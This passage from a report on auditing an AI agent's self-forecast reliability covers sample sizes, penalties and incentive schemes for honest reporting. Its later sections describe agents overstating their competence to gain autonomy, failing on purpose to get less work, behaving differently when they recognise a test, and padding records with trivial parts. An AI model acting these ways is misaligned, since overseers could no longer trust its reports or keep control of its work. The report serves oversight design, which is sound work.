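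Good agents often fail this test. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 30% chance of completing 119 parts without a failure, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has an 89% chance. The team should fix the size of the sample beforehand, because extending it to 188 parts whenever the first 119 contain one failure raises the risk from 5% to 7.5% that an agent with a success rate of exactly 97.5% will pass.

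The audit may also cost more than it saves. If a thorough check costs $40, 119 checks cost $4,760. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time costs the shop an average of $10 per part when it works alone and $22 when supervised. Letting it work alone saves $12 per part, so the audit pays for itself only after about 400 parts. A shop with less work of this kind would do better to reduce the cost of a failure. If a failure cost $100, the threshold would be 75%, and the audit would need only 11 parts without a failure.

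The team also needs a rule for taking permission away. If the agent succeeds 97.5% of the time, the team should expect about three failures in 119 parts and would see seven or more only 3% of the time. An agent with seven or more failures should therefore lose permission to work alone. With one to six, the team can neither confirm nor rule out a 97.5% success rate, and new kinds of work should stay supervised, because too much supervision harms the shop less than too little.

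Large problems take far fewer audits to detect. Bodkin and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how many random audits are needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% of the work fails, 45 audits give a 90% chance and 90 audits give a 99% chance. If 25% fails, 9 and 17 audits are enough for the same chances.

Low forecasts can be checked with fewer outcomes because failures are common. Suppose the agent gives many parts a 50% forecast, so the shop hands them over, but the agent then succeeds in 15 of 20 random trials. If the forecasts were right, it would succeed 15 or more times only about 2% of the time, so they are probably too low. But the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 51% to 91%, so the trials don't establish that it has reached the 70% needed for supervised work. If the team runs this test on ten kinds of work with accurate 50% forecasts,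 it also has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. A second set of trials would help with both problems.

The team can add up the forecasts for each part to get the expected number of successes, even when the forecasts differ. If 50 supervised parts each have a forecast of 80%, the expected number is 40. If those forecasts are accurate, 34 or fewer successes would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

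### Detecting small overstatements

An agent rewarded for autonomy may overstate its reliability by only a few percentage points. Lovén and colleagues prove that the number of outcomes needed to detect an overstatement grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting an overstatement half as large requires halving the random error in the measured success rate. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of outcomes, so halving it takes four times as many outcomes.

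In their test, the team compares the success rate with the point halfway between the forecast and the suspected true rate. To keep both the risk of a false accusation and the risk of missing an overstatement of size Δ below *e*, it is enough to have

2 ln(1/*e*)/Δ²

outcomes. This works for any forecast, so it is often more than the team needs. The last column gives approximate numbers for a forecast of 80%, with both risks at 5%.

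| Overstatement | Enough for any forecast | Needed at a forecast of 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 points | 67 | 25 |
| 10 points | 600 | 200 |
| 5 points | 2,397 | 750 |
| 1 point | 59,915 | 17,600 |

A few dozen outcomes would be enough to reveal the overconfidence of 30 points or more that researchers found in coding agents, but almost no organization would notice a one-point overstatement. This is why Lovén and colleagues' commitment solution relies on blocking departures from the plan rather than detecting them.

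Forecasts of 100% are easier to test, because a single failure disproves them. If the true success rate is 97.5%, 119 outcomes have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Halving the gap between the forecast and the true rate only about doubles the number of outcomes needed.

The team should audit each kind of work separately, because an agent can look perfectly calibrated overall by giving every kind the same forecast. Suppose the agent succeeds at 99.5% of order forms and 92% of refund calculations, and four fifths of its work is order forms. A 98% forecast for both would match its overall success rate, but a sample of 30 audited refund calculations would have a 92% chance of including at least one failure.

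### Whom to check, and what penalty is enough

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) ask how few checks are needed to keep reports honest. In their example, students mark their own home exams, and a teacher can make some of them resit under supervision. Grades run from 0 to 1, and every student wants a higher one. The scheme must never give an honest student less than they deserve, and the lowest grade it can give is −*ξ*.

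The teacher chooses a cut-off, *γ*. Anyone who reports *γ* or less gets *γ* without a check. The teacher checks a higher report, *t*, with probability

(*t* − *γ*)/(*t* + *ξ*).

Students get the grade they reported unless a check shows that it was false, in which case they get −*ξ*. Under the formula, a false report above the cut-off earns exactly *γ* on average. Honest students get at least that much, so lying never raises a student's average grade. Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme meeting the same requirements can have both fewer checks and smaller unearned grades.

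With a cut-off of 0.5, the chance of a check is:

| Lowest grade | Report of 0.80 | Report of 0.98 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 38% | 49% |
| −1 | 17% | 24% |
| −4 | 6% | 10% |

The teacher would need a lowest grade of about −8.6 to check only 5% of the students who report 0.98. Even without negative grades, the scheme can save a lot of checking when most students do fairly well. With a typical spread of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, checking 20% of students would keep the average unearned grade below 0.05.

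The result supports auditing parts marked *alone* more often than the rest, because the highest forecasts give the agent the most freedom. But the scheme assumes a check reveals a student's exact competence. A check on one part of an agent's work shows only whether the agent succeeded or failed, so it can't distinguish an honest forecast of 80% from a false one.

Meir and colleagues therefore also design schemes for noisy checks. In the simplest, the chance of a check equals the report. An unchecked report of *t* earns *t* + 0.25, while a checked one earns 1.25 for a success and −0.75 for a failure. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average is

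2*pt* − *t*² + 0.25,

which is highest when *t* equals *p*. This makes honesty the best strategy but would be useless to the shop, because the team would check 98% of the parts that have a forecast of 98%. The scheme can make do with a tenth as many checks, but a failed check then earns about −100.

Meir and colleagues show that if an auditor applies a proper scoring rule to the checked reports and takes the rest at face value, people can gain by misreporting unless everyone is checked. Suppose a teacher checks 10% of reports, and a student whose true level is 0.80 reports 0.98. Under the Brier score, the student loses about 0.003 points on average from the checks and gains 0.16 from unchecked reports.

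The shop's main penalty is to withdraw permission to work alone. Suppose the team audits 5% of parts, and an agent with an 80% chance of success claims 98%. Each part it does alone then carries a 1% risk of an audited failure (5% × 20%). To cancel the benefit of doing one part alone, a failure would have to bar the agent from doing the next 100 alone. An honest agent that succeeds 99% of the time would run a risk of only 0.05% per part, so it would lose the equivalent of one part in 20. That loss is tolerable, but the rule is harsher than the statistics justify, because one failure is weak evidence about whether an agent's success rate has reached 97.5%.

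Bodkin and colleagues instead escalate the consequences of failed audits. A first failure pauses any release that depends on the work. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the team's right to release anything is suspended and the releases already affected are rolled back. After a first failure, the shop could audit more parts of the same kind and withdraw permission if it finds more failures.

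A penalty can make an agent honest only if it affects how the agent behaves. The shop's agent was trained before the shop started using it and may not care, or even remember, that it lost a permission. The audit can still change behaviour if the supplier uses the results in training. Meir and colleagues also assume that everyone knows their own competence, so an agent that sincerely overestimates itself would get the same penalty as a liar. This matters little for permissions because the shop needs protection from both.

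In the model, a better result in a check never lowers the grade, so an agent that wants a high grade can't gain by failing on purpose. An agent that wants less work might, so the audit has to rely on random trials to find it.

### How the audit can fail

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for this ability, notes that a model may behave well when it thinks somebody is testing it, or badly when it thinks its actions have no consequences. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspecting a test made the model safer, and in one case it wrote that the right response to the test might be to refuse, then went ahead anyway. *The Evaluation Differential*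 (2026) cites an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts, but a model can also recognise a test without saying so.

Auditing finished work avoids most of this problem, because the agent did the work before anyone chose it for the audit. But an agent might be more careful under supervision than alone, so 119 supervised successes don't guarantee the same results afterwards. The team should audit a larger share of the first parts that the agent does alone.

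A model update makes the record out of date. If the shop completes ten refund calculations a week, it takes 12 weeks to collect 119, and a new model may arrive before then. To save time, the team can keep old parts with their starting code and checked results, and have the new model attempt them in a copy of that code. This can reveal a sharp drop in performance within days. The team still needs outcomes from new work, because the new model might recognise the old parts as tests or have seen the solutions in training. Until it has enough of them, the team should supervise work that the old model did alone. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the version stored with each declaration shows where one record ends and the next begins.

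Dividing a task into many easy parts can make an agent's record look better than it should. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of getting the refund calculation right and adds nine trivial parts, each with a 99.9% chance. The average success rate over the ten parts is 97.9%, which is above the threshold for working alone, though the calculation is no safer. The shop limits this by defining the parts itself. It can also sample parts in proportion to what their failure would cost, so that it rarely picks trivial ones, and check whether whole jobs work as well as their parts.

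Some outcomes, such as how to book foreign refunds, stay uncertain even after a careful check, and the agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for a clear result. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent reviewed data analyses and estimated how often a repeat with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the results of repeated runs when the data contained a real effect, and 0.18 when they didn't.

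The team can run such a part several times. If the agent recommends three different currency rules in five attempts, its choice is unreliable, but even if it recommends the same rule every time, it may be repeating a mistake. The team should record these parts as unchecked instead of counting them as successes. If an error might not appear until the end of the financial year, the team should leave the result open until then.
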